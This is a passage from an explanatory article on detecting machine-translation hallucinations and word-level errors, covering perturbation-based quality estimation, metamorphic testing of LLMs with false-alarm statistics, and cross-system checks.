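Researchers with access to a model's internal values can also measure how much each source word contributes to the output. Ferrando and colleagues found that the source contributed little when their model hallucinated, but Xu and colleagues found that it contributed slightly more to hallucinations than to normal translations. The results may differ because Ferrando and colleagues disturbed the translation itself, while Xu and colleagues altered the source. In the hallucinations Xu and colleagues studied, most of the contribution came from a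 few source words and hardly changed from one output word to the next. They used these patterns to build a detector for natural hallucinations, and it outperformed a classifier based on estimated quality. Users of a commercial service usually can't see the internal values this detector uses.

### Finding the doubtful word

The tests above flag whole sentences. In *Perturbation-based QE* (2023), Dinh and Niehues try to identify which words are wrong. Quality estimation (QE) means judging a translation without a reference. Their method needs no training and no access to the model's internal values.

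The program replaces a source word several times with different words, translates each version, and matches the words of each new translation with those of the original one. It then repeats this for the other source words. For each source word it alters, it sorts the words of the original translation into three groups:

- A *direct outcome* is the translation of the altered word itself, and it should change nearly every time.
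- A *consistent* word stays the same.
- An *inconsistent* word changes although it doesn't translate the altered word.

The program counts how many different versions of an output word appear when a source word is replaced. If the count exceeds a set percentage of the replacements, it treats the output word as a direct outcome, meaning the translation of the replaced word. It then counts how many other source words influence each output word, and marks the output word as bad if there are too many.

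Fadaee and Monz's German sentence means "I am relieved and very humble". The translation of *erleichtert* ("relieved") should depend mainly on that word. If it also changes when the program replaces *sehr* ("very") and several other words, that translation is probably uncertain. Unlike a single quality score, the method can show a reader which source words caused the change.

However, some words should depend on others, as a Russian past-tense verb does on its subject. The program therefore allows a few influences on a word before marking it as bad, which should prevent some false alarms, but raising this limit also lets more real errors through. A model that always translates "post" as *Beitrag* could pass at any limit, because a confident error can be as stable as a correct translation.

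The method labels each word, so researchers can compare its labels directly with the words that human annotators mark as wrong. This is a stricter test than checking whether a flagged sentence contains an error somewhere, because a program could pass that check by flagging the wrong words in a sentence that has an error elsewhere.

### What to conclude from an alarm or from silence

Cho and colleagues provide the best figures on how reliable an alarm is, although they didn't test translation. They checked 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in 561,267 tests. The tasks were answering questions about a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming how two things in a text are related. The relation failed in 18% of the tests, ranging from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2.

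The researchers checked 967 alarms by hand and judged 62% of them to be real. They took three alarms from every combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of alarm count as much as common ones, and the share of real alarms overall may be different. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes their testing program, gives false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a bad alteration. In one case, the program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" and still expected the same answer.

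A real alarm shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. Because the test data had labels, Cho and colleagues could also check whether the answer to the original input was correct. The table, calculated from their rounded averages, shows how often that answer was wrong.

| Task | All tests | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | 24% | 25% | 24% |
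| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29% | 32% | 28% |
| Sentiment | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| Relation between two things | 87% | 88% | 86% |

Within each task, an alarm hardly changed the chance that the original answer was wrong, so many of the faults must have been in the answers to the altered inputs. The absence of an alarm was no more informative, because a model that misunderstood the original text often misunderstood the altered version in the same way. The figures for the last task are inflated because the data set accepted only one answer where several could be right.

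If translation behaves similarly, an alarm from a typo test is evidence that the system handles typos badly, but only weak evidence that it mistranslated the clean sentence. Anyone who wants to correct that translation still has to read it, though alarms can help them decide which sentences to read first, especially if the test uses a relation with a low false-alarm rate.

Repeating a failed test can rule out some accidental failures. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine times each. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, including the first, and 8% never failed again. But a test that fails every time doesn't necessarily reveal a translation error, because a badly altered input may be causing the failure in every run. Among the failures they had checked by hand, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms recurred in every run.

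Another option is to translate the sentence with a second system, preferably one with different training data. In the multilingual study, switching from one M2M model to another often failed to correct fluent hallucinations, so agreement between two M2M models is weak evidence that a translation is right. Switching to NLLB, which comes from a different family, improved the hallucinated translations much more.

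A sentence that isn't flagged may have a good translation or the same bad one each time. Combining tests helps because PatInv can catch some errors that a test for sameness would pass. With a few reference translations, a tester can also check quality. *Towards General Error Diagnosis via Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (2023) counts a test as passed only if the original translation is of high quality and the altered sentence's translation is of similar quality. A model that makes the same serious mistake in both translations therefore fails, even if the two are identical.
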